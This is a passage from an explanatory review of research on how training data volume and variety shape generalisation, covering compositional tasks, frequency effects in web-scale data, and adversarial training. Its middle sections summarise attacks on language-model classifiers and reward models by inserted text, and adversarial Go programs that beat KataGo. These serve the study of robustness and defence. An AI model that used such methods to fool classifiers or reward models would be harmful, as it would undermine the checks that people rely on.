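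The radio-frequency network did extend from pairs to larger groups. Park and Sengupta trained it only on two-port examples and tested it with up to five ports. The median error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025, because the physical response of five ports is built from the responses of pairs. But some patterns were much harder, and the 95th-percentile error more than tripled, from 0.061 to 0.193.

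## Experiments on combining steps in language and reasoning

A network that draws a red square can handle the colour and the shape more or less separately. In many language and reasoning tasks, the parts to be combined are steps, and each step uses the result of the one before. A network can perform every step correctly on its own and still fail on a sequence of steps that was not in its training data.

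### Translating commands

Lake and Baroni published a test called SCAN in 2018. A network has to translate commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one version, the verb "jump" appears in the training data only as a one-word command, while three other verbs also appear in longer commands. The network must then translate longer commands that contain "jump". Standard networks scored close to zero, despite training on about 13,200 examples.

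CFQ, a set of questions for a network to translate into database queries, followed in 2020. Its designers introduced a way to measure how new the combinations in a test are. They split the questions so that individual elements are about equally frequent in training and testing, while their combinations differ as much as possible. Transformers did worse the more the combinations differed, as Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) recount in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*.

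Many researchers responded to these failures by designing special networks. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, changed SCAN's training data instead. They added new verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", that follow the same grammar as "walk", and removed other examples to keep the training set from growing. "Jump" still appeared only once, on its own. As they added more verbs, ordinary transformers' accuracy on the "jump" commands rose to nearly 100 percent. In one setting, a transformer did well with about 2,000 examples, less than a fifth of the original number.

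The new verbs helped only if enough of them appeared in several different commands. Transformers struggled with a training set in which 10 percent of the verbs each appeared in 500 longer commands, 30 percent in ten, and the rest in one.

Patel and colleagues found that the network's internal representation of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs as they added more verbs, which may be why the network applied the same rules to it. They also showed that a network can lose this ability. They trained a transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, then trained it further on the original SCAN data. The network did very poorly on "jump" when the further training could change every parameter, but was almost always right when it could change only the input and output layers.

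Moisio and colleagues extended the argument from words to sentence structures. They used COGS, a test in which a network translates sentences into logical formulas. In one part of COGS, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training but as subjects in the test. A transformer got 2.1 percent of these test sentences right. After 60 percent more training sentences were added, with new words in the same structures, it got 1.7 percent right.

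Adding a different kind of noun phrase, such as "a man painting the spaceship", worked better. In an earlier version of the experiment, this raised accuracy from 0 to 32 percent when the new phrases appeared as both subjects and objects, although results varied widely between runs. When the new phrases appeared only as subjects, accuracy was only 0.2 percent. The network seems to have needed examples of different kinds of noun phrase filling the same positions.

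Pretrained language models handle this part of COGS easily, according to a 2025 study by Jabbar and colleagues that Moisio and colleagues discuss. But the models' pretraining text already contained the sentence structure, so only the particular sentences were new. The result therefore does not show how many examples the models would need to handle a structure they had never seen.

### Two-hop questions

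To answer "Where was Ann's mother born?", a network needs two facts: who Ann's mother is and where that person was born. Researchers call this a two-hop question. If the network has to answer without first writing down the mother's name, it must combine the two facts internally.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, studied a simplified version of this task. Each question consists of three tokens from a set of n. One table converts the first two tokens into an intermediate value, and a second table combines that value with the third token to give the answer. The researchers filled both tables at random and gave the network only the questions and final answers.

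A network can still work out some answers that were not in its training data. Suppose that Ann's mother and Ben's teacher are the same person, but the training data don't include this fact. If the data give both the same birthplace and the same employer, the network can start to treat the two descriptions as interchangeable. If it then learns the home town of Ben's teacher, it can infer the home town of Ann's mother. Chang and colleagues call this pattern matching. It can answer an unseen question only if a chain of such substitutions links a training example to that question. On questions without such a chain, their networks did no better than chance.

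With 50 tokens, accuracy on new combinations of familiar table entries jumped to nearly 100 percent only at around 20,000 training examples, about a third of the 61,000 combinations that the training data could include. A network could in principle treat two descriptions as interchangeable because of one shared answer, in which case 5,000 examples would have been enough. A network trained on 10,000 examples was instead much more accurate on questions backed by several shared answers, and it learned the others slowly.

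Chang and colleagues proved that if a learner needs k shared answers before it treats two descriptions as interchangeable, the number of examples required is proportional to n^(2.5 − 0.5/k), ignoring logarithmic factors. A rough count gives the same exponent. There are n² pairs of first and second tokens, so with N examples, each pair appears with m = N/n² different third tokens. Two pairs have about m²/n third tokens in common on average, and when this number is small, the chance that they have k in common is roughly (m²/n)ᵏ. About n pairs lead to each intermediate value, so each pair has about n possible partners. It needs a link to at least one of them, so n × (m²/n)ᵏ must be about 1. Solving for m and multiplying by n² gives the formula.

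The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. The measured exponent was 2.26. Doubling the number of tokens therefore takes about 4.8 times as much data, while the number of possible questions rises eightfold.

The exponent of this growth rate stayed about the same in versions of GPT-2 with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Mamba, which has a different architecture, also had an exponent within the predicted range. Larger networks may still need somewhat less data, but by about the same factor at every n.

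Adding steps made the task harder, with the exponent rising to 2.58 for three hops. Chang and colleagues relate this to a 2025 finding by Yao and colleagues that the amount of data needed for multi-hop questions in natural language rises sharply with the number of hops.

A task can be much harder without having more steps. In another of Chang and colleagues' tasks, the second token affected both the first step and the second. Two descriptions with the same intermediate value were therefore interchangeable only if they also had the same second token, which left far fewer useful substitutions. Under the same training schedule, GPT-2 failed to master new combinations even when trained on 50,000 examples, which was most of the possible ones. It reached 96 percent accuracy only after 36,000 passes through the data, and increasing its size to 1.5 billion parameters did not help significantly.

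### Facts that the second step cannot use

The networks in those experiments never saw the individual facts. Language models often see them but can still fail to combine them. Zhang and Chen (2026) tested this in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* with an invented world of two separate groups, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts. The training data stated every fact about both groups and included 10,000 two-hop sentences, all about the first group. Zhang and Chen then raised the number of two-hop sentences to 20,000.

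They trained an ordinary transformer with eight layers and a looped transformer, which passes its input through the same four layers twice. Some networks learned to predict only the final answer of each sentence, while others learned to predict every word, as language models do. The table gives average accuracy on new two-hop questions. For the networks that learned to predict every word, it gives the highest accuracy reached during training, after smoothing over time.

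| Network and training | First group, 10,000 sentences | First group, 20,000 sentences | Second group, 20,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, answers only | 20 percent | 100 percent | 2 percent |
| Ordinary, answers only | 10 percent | 74 percent | 0 percent |
| Looped, every word | 3 percent | 15 percent | 0 percent |
| Ordinary, every word | 4 percent | 30 percent | 0 percent |

More two-hop sentences helped with the first group but hardly at all with the second. An ordinary transformer looks up the first fact in its earlier layers and the second fact in its later ones, so the later layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second step. Training on two-hop sentences about the first group encourages the network to store that group's facts in its later layers, but no number of these sentences encourages it to store the second group's facts there.

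A looped transformer can use one copy of each fact for both steps, but the result of the first step reaches the second pass as an internal state, which differs from the form in which the network normally receives a name. Zhang and Chen designed looped networks that convert the result back into the form of an input word before the second pass. When trained only on answers, with the original 10,000 two-hop sentences, two of their three designs correctly answered 98 to 100 percent of questions about the second group. When they removed the conversion from one of these designs, accuracy fell to about 2 percent, even though the network still identified the intermediate entity in at least 99.9 percent of cases.

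Training on every word made this ability less stable. The best design reached an average peak of 78 percent on the second group, then fell to 49 percent by the end of training. It could still recall both facts, so the loss occurred in the second step, but Zhang and Chen do not know why.

More data may still help looped networks. Zhang and Chen used two or four two-hop sentences for each fact about the first group. They cite two earlier studies in which looped networks learned to answer such questions, with about seven and 13 two-hop facts per single fact. In the study that used about seven, an ordinary transformer with the same amount of computation still failed. All these networks were small, so the results may not carry over to large language models.

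### Writing out the steps

A network can avoid much of this difficulty by writing down the intermediate results. When Chang and colleagues trained networks to do this, the exponent for three-hop questions fell from 2.58 to 1.76. With ten times as many tokens, the data needed would grow about 58-fold instead of 380-fold. The exponents for two, three and five hops were nearly identical, which fits the theoretical result that the number of examples need not grow with the number of steps if the learner sees every step.

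Writing out the intermediate answer may also solve the storage problem. Once a network has written the name of Ann's mother, it can look up the mother's birthplace as it would for any other name in its input. Zhang and Chen's successful networks do something similar internally.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) gave transformers six functions, each a random table that replaces every letter with another, and asked them to apply two to six of them in a row. The networks trained on 80 percent of the possible sequences and were tested on the rest. Those that learned only from final outputs got none of the unseen sequences right, while those that also learned from the intermediate outputs were almost always right.

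Networks that work step by step still need suitable training data. Their accuracy fell when functions appeared in positions that were uncommon in training, and often when sequences were much longer or shorter than the training sequences. Writing out the steps also did not fully solve the task from Chang and colleagues in which one token affects both steps.

### One method for many combinations

In the two-hop experiments, each step is a table of unrelated facts, and the network has to learn every entry. A task with far more combinations can need far less variety in its training data if one method works for all of them.

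Substitution ciphers, which replace each letter of the alphabet with another, are an extreme case because there are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, of them. In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) trained a transformer to recover English quotations from encrypted text without being told which cipher was used. They varied the number of different ciphers in training while keeping the total number of training examples fixed. The network decoded text in unseen ciphers almost perfectly when trained on 1,500 ciphers, but not when trained on 1,000.

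The figure of 1,500 refers to ciphers, not examples. The network also trained on a large share of a collection of 500,000 quotations, from which it could learn patterns of English that hold for any cipher, such as which letters are more common and which sequences form words. Shen and Smith found signs that the network's early layers relied more on letter frequencies and its later layers on whole words.

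Letter substitutions missing from the training data cannot explain the failure with 1,000 ciphers, because each of the 676 possible substitutions would have occurred in about 38 of them. Memorisation is a more likely explanation. The networks that failed on new ciphers reduced their training error faster than those that succeeded, which suggests that they had learned the particular ciphers they were trained on. When there were more ciphers, learning a general method of decoding may have become easier than memorising them.

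Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They trained a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers instead of showing it worked solutions. They removed all puzzles built on the pattern A/B + C from the training data, along with all its four-number extensions, such as A/B + C + D. The model still learned to use the three-number pattern correctly, and then its extensions.

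Before the additional training, the model could already write expressions with these patterns, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that required them. Reinforcement learning on other patterns therefore seems to have taught it when to use an ability it already had. Similarly, the robot of Wang and colleagues needed only a few demonstrations to apply familiar movements to new tasks.

The model also improved on puzzles with more numbers than it had trained on. After training on puzzles with three and four numbers, it solved 68 percent of five-number puzzles and 41 percent of six-number ones at least once in 32 attempts. But some patterns remained difficult. The model was right 88 percent of the time when it divided one two-number expression by another, but only 61 percent of the time when it divided a single number by a three-number expression. Park and colleagues had made all patterns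 about equally common in training, so rarity cannot explain the difference. They suggest that the second pattern is harder because the model has to write the first number and the division sign before it has worked out the rest.

### More variety or more volume

In the SCAN, COGS and cipher experiments, greater variety improved results even when the amount of data stayed about the same. Developers face a similar choice between more variety and more data when they train AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as web search and computer code. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using automatically generated training tasks.

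Varied tasks are hard to generate because many turn out to be impossible with the available tools. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using the tools first and then writing questions whose answers followed from the results. They used 373 tools, some for general use and others for finance, biology, medicine and academic research. Each task came with its own set of 15 to 50 tools.

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 48,000 demonstrations and 3,200 reinforcement learning tasks raised its average score by 22 points across nine benchmarks that differed from the training tasks. That gain reflects the whole training procedure. In a separate comparison designed to isolate the effect of variety, adding variety helped more on unfamiliar tasks than adding examples did, even with a quarter of the data. A model trained on the same amount of data but with only search and browsing tools did well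 on search and browsing research tasks but improved little or got worse on others.

These results agree with the small experiments, but the two measure different things. In the image grids, every shape and colour appeared in training, and more variety meant more combinations of them. Chen and colleagues varied both the tools and the ways tasks combined them. Some of the benefit may therefore come from seeing more kinds of tools rather than from learning to recombine familiar ones.

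### Combinations that are new only in form

Pruthi and colleagues argue that some reported successes come from how researchers divide their data into training and test sets. Two sequences of steps can have the same effect. For example, sorting the letters of a word and then picking the most common one gives the same answer as picking the most common letter and then sorting the result. If one sequence is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a network can answer correctly without learning to combine the steps.

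To test this, they trained networks on sequences of six simple text operations, including sorting, keeping only the vowels and shifting each letter forward by one. The networks learned only from final outputs. Accuracy was close to zero when no test sequence had an equivalent in the training data, and between 70 and 80 percent when every test sequence had one. The results with random letter tables fit this pattern. No two sequences of tables had the same effect, and networks that learned only from final outputs failed on all the unseen ones.

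The result depends on what counts as equivalent. Pruthi and colleagues grouped two sequences together if they gave the same output for at least 1 percent of inputs, and they kept each group entirely in either training or testing. When they required a match on 95 percent of inputs instead, accuracy was 84 percent even with no groups shared. They attribute this to weaker overlaps that the stricter definition misses. But a 1 percent threshold also groups sequences that usually give different outputs, so the test sequences may have differed from the training sequences in other ways. The experiment shows that these networks relied on similarities between training and test sequences, not only on exact equivalence.

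This criticism applies more to some of the successes above than to others. Every cipher has a different effect, so a network cannot decode a new one by reusing one it has seen. Park and colleagues treated expressions that differ only in the order of addition or multiplication as the same pattern, which prevents the most obvious overlaps in Countdown. Many other studies split their data at random without checking for equivalent sequences.

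Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect in a larger pretrained model, Llama 3-8B, which they trained to predict the output of short programs. The programs came from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that includes several solutions to each problem. Accuracy rose substantially when the training data contained other solutions to the test problems, but barely improved when the same amount of data contained only solutions to different problems. Replacing the function names with random strings did not remove the effect. Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalent programs are the only explanation, because they could not control how the programs differed in length and structure.

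## Experiments that train against adversarial inputs

In the experiments on unseen combinations, researchers chose which inputs to leave out of training, whereas an attacker searches for any input that a network gets wrong. Adversarial training, the usual defence, runs a similar search during training.

### The training loop

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its average error on the training examples. Adversarial training instead reduces the average of the worst errors an attacker could cause by changing each example. For an image x with correct label y, the worst error is the maximum of L(f(x + δ), y) over all allowed changes δ, where f is the network and L measures how wrong its answer is.

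At each step, the training program takes a batch of images and searches for the allowed change to each one that most increases the network's error. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered images, which keep their original labels. The adjusted network has different weaknesses, so the next step needs a new search.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with the usual ten-step search for adversarial inputs takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary step.

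The search also checks only a tiny share of the possible changes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, and the standard test lets an attacker change each number by up to 8 in either direction. That allows about 17³⁰⁷², or 10³⁷⁸⁰, versions of a typical image. The training program tries a few of them and trains the network on one. It never tries changes outside the limits, such as a larger change to a few pixels.

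How robust a network appears therefore depends on the test. Replaying a fixed attack shows only whether the network has learned to resist that attack. A new search for adversarial inputs, run against the trained network, is a harder test, and a kind of attack that was absent from training is usually harder still.

### More images from generative models

For the CIFAR-10 results here, researchers searched for new adversarial inputs against each trained network, within the same limits as in training. Schmidt and colleagues reported 47 percent accuracy under attack, and by 2019 Carmon and colleagues had reached 62.5 percent with 500,000 unlabelled images.

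Researchers then turned to generative models, which can produce as many new images as training requires. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reports 66.10 percent accuracy under attack with images from generative models trained only on the original 50,000 training images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports 70.69 percent with a newer generative model, but only 42.67 percent on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training images divided among 100 classes instead of ten.

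Generated images help even though the generative model was trained only on the original training set. One possible reason is that, as with unlabelled images, the training program can search each extra image for changes that alter the network's answer, even if the image adds no new information about the classes. This would fit a surprising result in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, where even unrealistic images made of random numbers improved robustness.

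Bartoldson and colleagues raised the figure to 73.71 percent, the best published result at the time, with 300 million generated images. That is 600 times as many extra images as Carmon and colleagues used, for a gain of about 11 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the networks, training methods and test attacks also changed.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains when classifiers trained on a generative model's images are also trained to match its internal representations.

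### Scaling laws for robustness

To estimate how far more data and larger networks could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured by how closely the images' statistics matched those of real ones. One of their scaling laws has the form

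L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and L is a measure of error that combines altered and unaltered images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E remains however large they become. The values of B and E depend on image quality. The fitted formula also predicted the error well for two sets of generated images that the researchers had left out of the fit.

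Poor images made extra data less useful. With ten times as much computation, it was best to train on about 1.9 times as many of the worst images and use the remaining computation for a larger network. With much better images, it was best to train on about 2.7 times as many.

The scaling laws also suggested that the network that held the previous record was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of that size on more images, and accuracy under attack rose from 70.69 to 71.59 percent.

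Even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90 percent. To find out why, three members of the team classified the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network still got wrong. Assuming they would classify the other images correctly, their average accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46 percent.

The attack had made the original object in some images unrecognisable or made it look like something else, so their labels were no longer correct. With help from GPT-4's answers, the researchers judged 727 images invalid for this reason. Removing them raises the network's accuracy to 79.49 percent and estimated human accuracy to 96.46 percent, so faulty test images explain only part of the network's errors.

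The match between the predicted ceiling and human accuracy could be a coincidence. The human accuracy figure comes from only three people, all from the research team, who viewed images that the attacker had chosen to fool the network rather than people. The ceiling comes from extrapolating far beyond the experiments.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Training their best network took more than 10²¹ operations. They did not state how many images human accuracy would require, but their formulas allow a rough estimate. Training a network with N parameters on D images takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, so N × D would be about 1.3 × 10²⁶. They also found that N and D should grow at about the same rate when the images are of good quality. If N and D are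 therefore about equal, the network would need roughly 10 trillion images to learn ten classes.

This estimate assumes current training methods, and better ones could reduce it greatly. It also comes from one dataset, one family of networks and one limit on the attacker.

### Language models of different sizes

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger language models are harder to fool. The models came from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and had between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. The attacker could add a short piece of text to the input, and an attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

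Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, attacks succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on the task of comparing the lengths of two words.

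*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) gives similar results for reward models, which score the quality of a text. Among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the one with 3 billion was generally the most robust. Attacks that insert sentences into the text worked better on larger models.

Increasing a model's size seems to help more reliably when nobody is searching for that particular model's weaknesses. *FLUKE* (2025) measured how much small changes of wording affected three Llama 3.1 models on mathematics problems. For spelling changes, the measured loss of robustness fell from 10 percent at 8 billion parameters to 2 percent at 70 billion, and did not improve further at 405 billion. For negation, the loss fell only from 22 to 17 percent, and was 18 percent for the largest model.

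*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that each tenfold increase in an image network's parameters lowered the average success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points. Most of the attacks in that average, such as random noise and image corruptions, were not tailored to the network, so the result is better evidence about unusual inputs than about a determined attacker.

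In Howe and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training had a much larger and more consistent effect than model size. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered texts to a growing collection, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that collection and ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90 percent to below 20 percent after five rounds, which added 1,000 altered texts in total. More rounds brought it below 5 percent for models of every size.

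The largest Pythia model trained for five rounds and the smallest for 60, which took 12,000 altered texts. Larger models needed fewer examples to become as robust as smaller ones, but each example took so much more computation that they used more in total. These numbers cover only the adversarial training, which came after all the models had trained on a vast amount of ordinary text and 20,000 examples of the task.

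Models trained against one strong attack also resisted a different, weaker attack and a longer search by the strong attack's method. Training against a weak attack, which altered texts only with random additions, was less useful. It lowered the strong attack's success rate against small models from above 95 percent to below 75 percent, and larger models improved less.

The protection could fail when the attacker moved the added text, which always came at the end of the input during training. When the attacker placed it nine tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the attacker placed it at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, although Howe and colleagues ran this test only once per model. The position of the text is a factor in the sense used earlier, and thousands of examples with the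 text in one position did not teach the models to handle a very different position.

Howe and colleagues found that, at every model size, attackers gained an advantage when both sides doubled their computation. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually overtake attackers if the trend continues. But the study tested only classifiers with at most about 12 billion parameters, far smaller than leading language models.

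### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Go programs should be easier to defend against adversarial inputs than language models. An attacker can make only legal moves, and the best programs play far better than any person. They also learn by playing against themselves, so they train against an opponent that plays to win.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program that won 97 percent of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker lost to human amateurs, but it could lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before the capture.

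KataGo still lost 72 percent of games to the attacker when it examined 10 million positions per move, rather than the 4,096 it normally examined in these tests. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 test games against the original attacker, even when it examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games against the retrained KataGo at the usual 4,096 positions per move.

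Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested further attacks and defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The table gives results from both studies, all with 4,096 positions searched per move.

| KataGo version | Attacker | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before retraining | Original attacker | 97 percent |
| May 2023, after five months of retraining | Original attacker, trained further | 47 percent |
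| December 2023, after a year of retraining | May 2023 attacker, trained further | 65 percent |
| May 2024, after retraining on positions from the attacker in the row above | Same attacker, unchanged | 3 percent |
| May 2024, same version | May 2023 attacker, trained further in a different way | 75 percent |

Each time, retraining stopped the attacker whose positions KataGo had trained on, but further training produced another attacker that worked. All the attackers in the table captured rings of stones, and the rings differed in shape in ways that people find minor. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings, which won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

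The researchers then ran nine rounds of attack and defence to prepare KataGo for new attackers. In each round, KataGo trained until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving, playing 18 percent of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. A new attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. Most versions of KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 59 percent of games against the last version.

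An attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds of adversarial training won 81 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Training this attacker took less than 5 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won only 4 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, so the nine rounds did provide some protection.

Learning to stop a known attacker took much less computation than training the attacker. In the first round, KataGo's results against the original attacker levelled off after the equivalent of 14 days on one graphics processor, while training that attacker had taken 2,223 days. Over all nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

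Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's. It lost 78 percent of its games to an attacker that captured rings of stones, so KataGo's type of network is not the cause of the weakness. They suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore such positions.

### One attack or all of them

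These experiments mostly measure how much data a network needs to resist one attack, not how much it needs to resist every attack. About 1,000 altered texts gave language models substantial protection against one method of attack, and KataGo learned to beat a known attacker from fewer than one in a thousand of its training games. This protection often did not extend far to other attacks in the tests with text at the start of the input and with newly trained Go attackers. The CIFAR-10 experiments tested resistance to every change within narrow limits, and the best network still failed on about a quarter of images after training on 300 million.

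If each distinct attack takes m examples to learn and there are K of them, a network needs about K × m examples in total. The experiments give rough values of m, but nobody knows K, which also depends on how broadly the network learns from each attack. A person who understands why a ring of stones is in danger can defend against every variant of the attack on it, so the variants count as one attack. For KataGo they count separately, because it needed new training for each variant it met.

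A long run of failed attacks also does not put an upper limit on K, because attackers learn from their failures and change their methods. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, but such collections have so far been small because finding each attack takes a lot of resources.

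## Counts in real training data: how accuracy follows frequency

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose exactly the data a network was trained on. Nobody chooses every page and photograph in the web data used to train large models, but researchers can count how often a fact, a concept or a pair of concepts occurs in those data. They then compare a model's accuracy on common and rare items.

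### How researchers count, and what can mislead them

The simplest way to count how often a text appears in training data is to search for exact matches. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that this gives a minimum, because it misses the same sentence with different punctuation. To count a fact such as Dante's birth in Florence, however it is worded, researchers can count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. That count can be too high, because a document may mention both without saying that Dante was born there.

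A link between frequency and accuracy also doesn't prove that one causes the other, because frequent items may be easier. For example, the numbers 10 and 20 are common in text and also easy to multiply. Researchers can check for this by retraining the model without the relevant documents, or by testing whether people also find the rare items harder.

### The first studies: trivia, arithmetic and photographs

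In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when its training data had around ten such documents, and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000. That is a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. At that rate, reaching 55 percent on the ten-document questions would take about 1,000 times as much text of the same kind.

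The counts were rough. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, and only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question.

The researchers ran both checks described above. People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them were most accurate on the rarest questions, so those questions were not harder to understand, though this does not test how hard the facts are to remember. The researchers also removed every document that matched a sample of questions, about 30 percent of the training data, and retrained a smaller model without them. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many matching documents but hardly changed on rare questions, which the original model had mostly got wrong. The documents were therefore a cause of the correct answers, but removing them all at once does not measure how much each one contributed.

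Larger versions of BLOOM did better on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend to estimate how large a model would have to be to do well on these questions. Their paper gives 10¹⁵ parameters in its introduction, about 6,000 times the size of the largest model they tested, and 10¹⁸ in its detailed analysis, about 6 million times that model's size.

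Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, ran a similar study of arithmetic with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Given two worked examples, it got 36 percent of multiplications right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the rarest tenth. The gap was 79 points when they counted how often both numbers appeared close together, and 90 when they counted how often the first number appeared with the answer. The model did much better at addition, where the gaps were 17 to 22 points.

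Even the rarer numbers occurred millions of times in the training data, yet the model had apparently not learned a method of multiplication that works equally well for all numbers. Some of the gap in accuracy may exist because common numbers are easier to multiply.

For images, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted 4,029 concepts in five datasets of up to 400 million captioned images. They tested CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and models that generate images. Performance on a concept followed the same pattern as in the trivia study:

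accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n),

where n is the number of training images that show the concept and mention it in the caption. Each tenfold increase in n adds the same b points.

Udandarao and colleagues call this an exponential need for data because, in their formula, the data needed grow exponentially with the desired gain in accuracy. This differs from the curse of dimensionality, where the data needed grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The formula compares different concepts within one dataset, so it does not directly measure how accuracy on a single concept would change if more images of it were added.

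The pattern remained after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and also appeared in models trained only on generated images. Near-copies of test images are therefore an unlikely explanation, but common concepts may still be easier to recognise.

Models' accuracy was also up to 20 points lower on a new test of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake, than on ImageNet. The gap narrowed among the larger models, which gained about 1.58 points on the rare concepts for every point they gained on ImageNet. Collecting images from another part of the web may not help much, because the same concepts tend to be rare in every dataset. Kandpal and colleagues found that the same facts also tend to be rare across text datasets.

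### Counting pairs of concepts

Counts of single concepts do not show whether a model also needs to see those concepts together. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP models on photographs whose objects had each appeared in the training data, but never all together. The models matched these photographs with captions almost as well as they matched photographs of familiar combinations.

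The researchers could predict success from the geometric mean of the objects' individual frequencies. If one object occurs a million times and another 100 times, the geometric mean is only 10,000, so one rare object lowers the expected accuracy for the whole combination. The test was somewhat lenient, because a photograph of three objects counted as a new combination even if every pair had appeared together in training.

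Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that word pairings in the training data do matter for accuracy. They compared how often two words appear in the same caption with how often they would if they occurred independently. This distinguishes unusual pairings from those that are infrequent only because the words themselves are rare.

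They then generated 200,000 images that each showed a familiar object with a second object. CLIP's accuracy at naming the familiar object was 14 points lower for the most unusual 5 percent of pairings than for the most typical 5 percent. Larger models narrowed the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. The image generator may have drawn unusual pairings badly, but a 10-point gap remained when they instead pasted a small picture of the second object onto a real photograph. Further training on such edited photographs reduced that gap to 1 point but made little difference on the generated images.

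The two studies' results may differ because they used different tests. A model can often find the right caption for an ordinary photograph by recognising any one of its objects, whereas Qu and Xie required it to name a particular object next to another that doesn't usually appear with it.

In *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, Guo and Wray (2026) counted verb-noun pairs, such as "cut onion", in the training data of a video model. They scored the model on how high it ranked the kitchen videos that matched a description.

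| Description | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Verb and noun seen together in training | 24.3 |
| Both words seen, but never together | 14.9 |
| Verb or noun never seen | 15.0 |

Scores were no higher for new pairs of familiar words than for pairs with an unfamiliar word. Among pairs seen in training, each tenfold increase in a pair's frequency was associated with a score about 7 points higher, after adjusting for the frequency of each word.

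A higher score did not necessarily mean that the model had understood the action. Guo and Wray replaced either the noun or the verb in correct descriptions. For frequent pairs, the model's preference for the right noun tended to be stronger, but its preference for the right verb tended to be slightly weaker.

### Rare facts in recent language models

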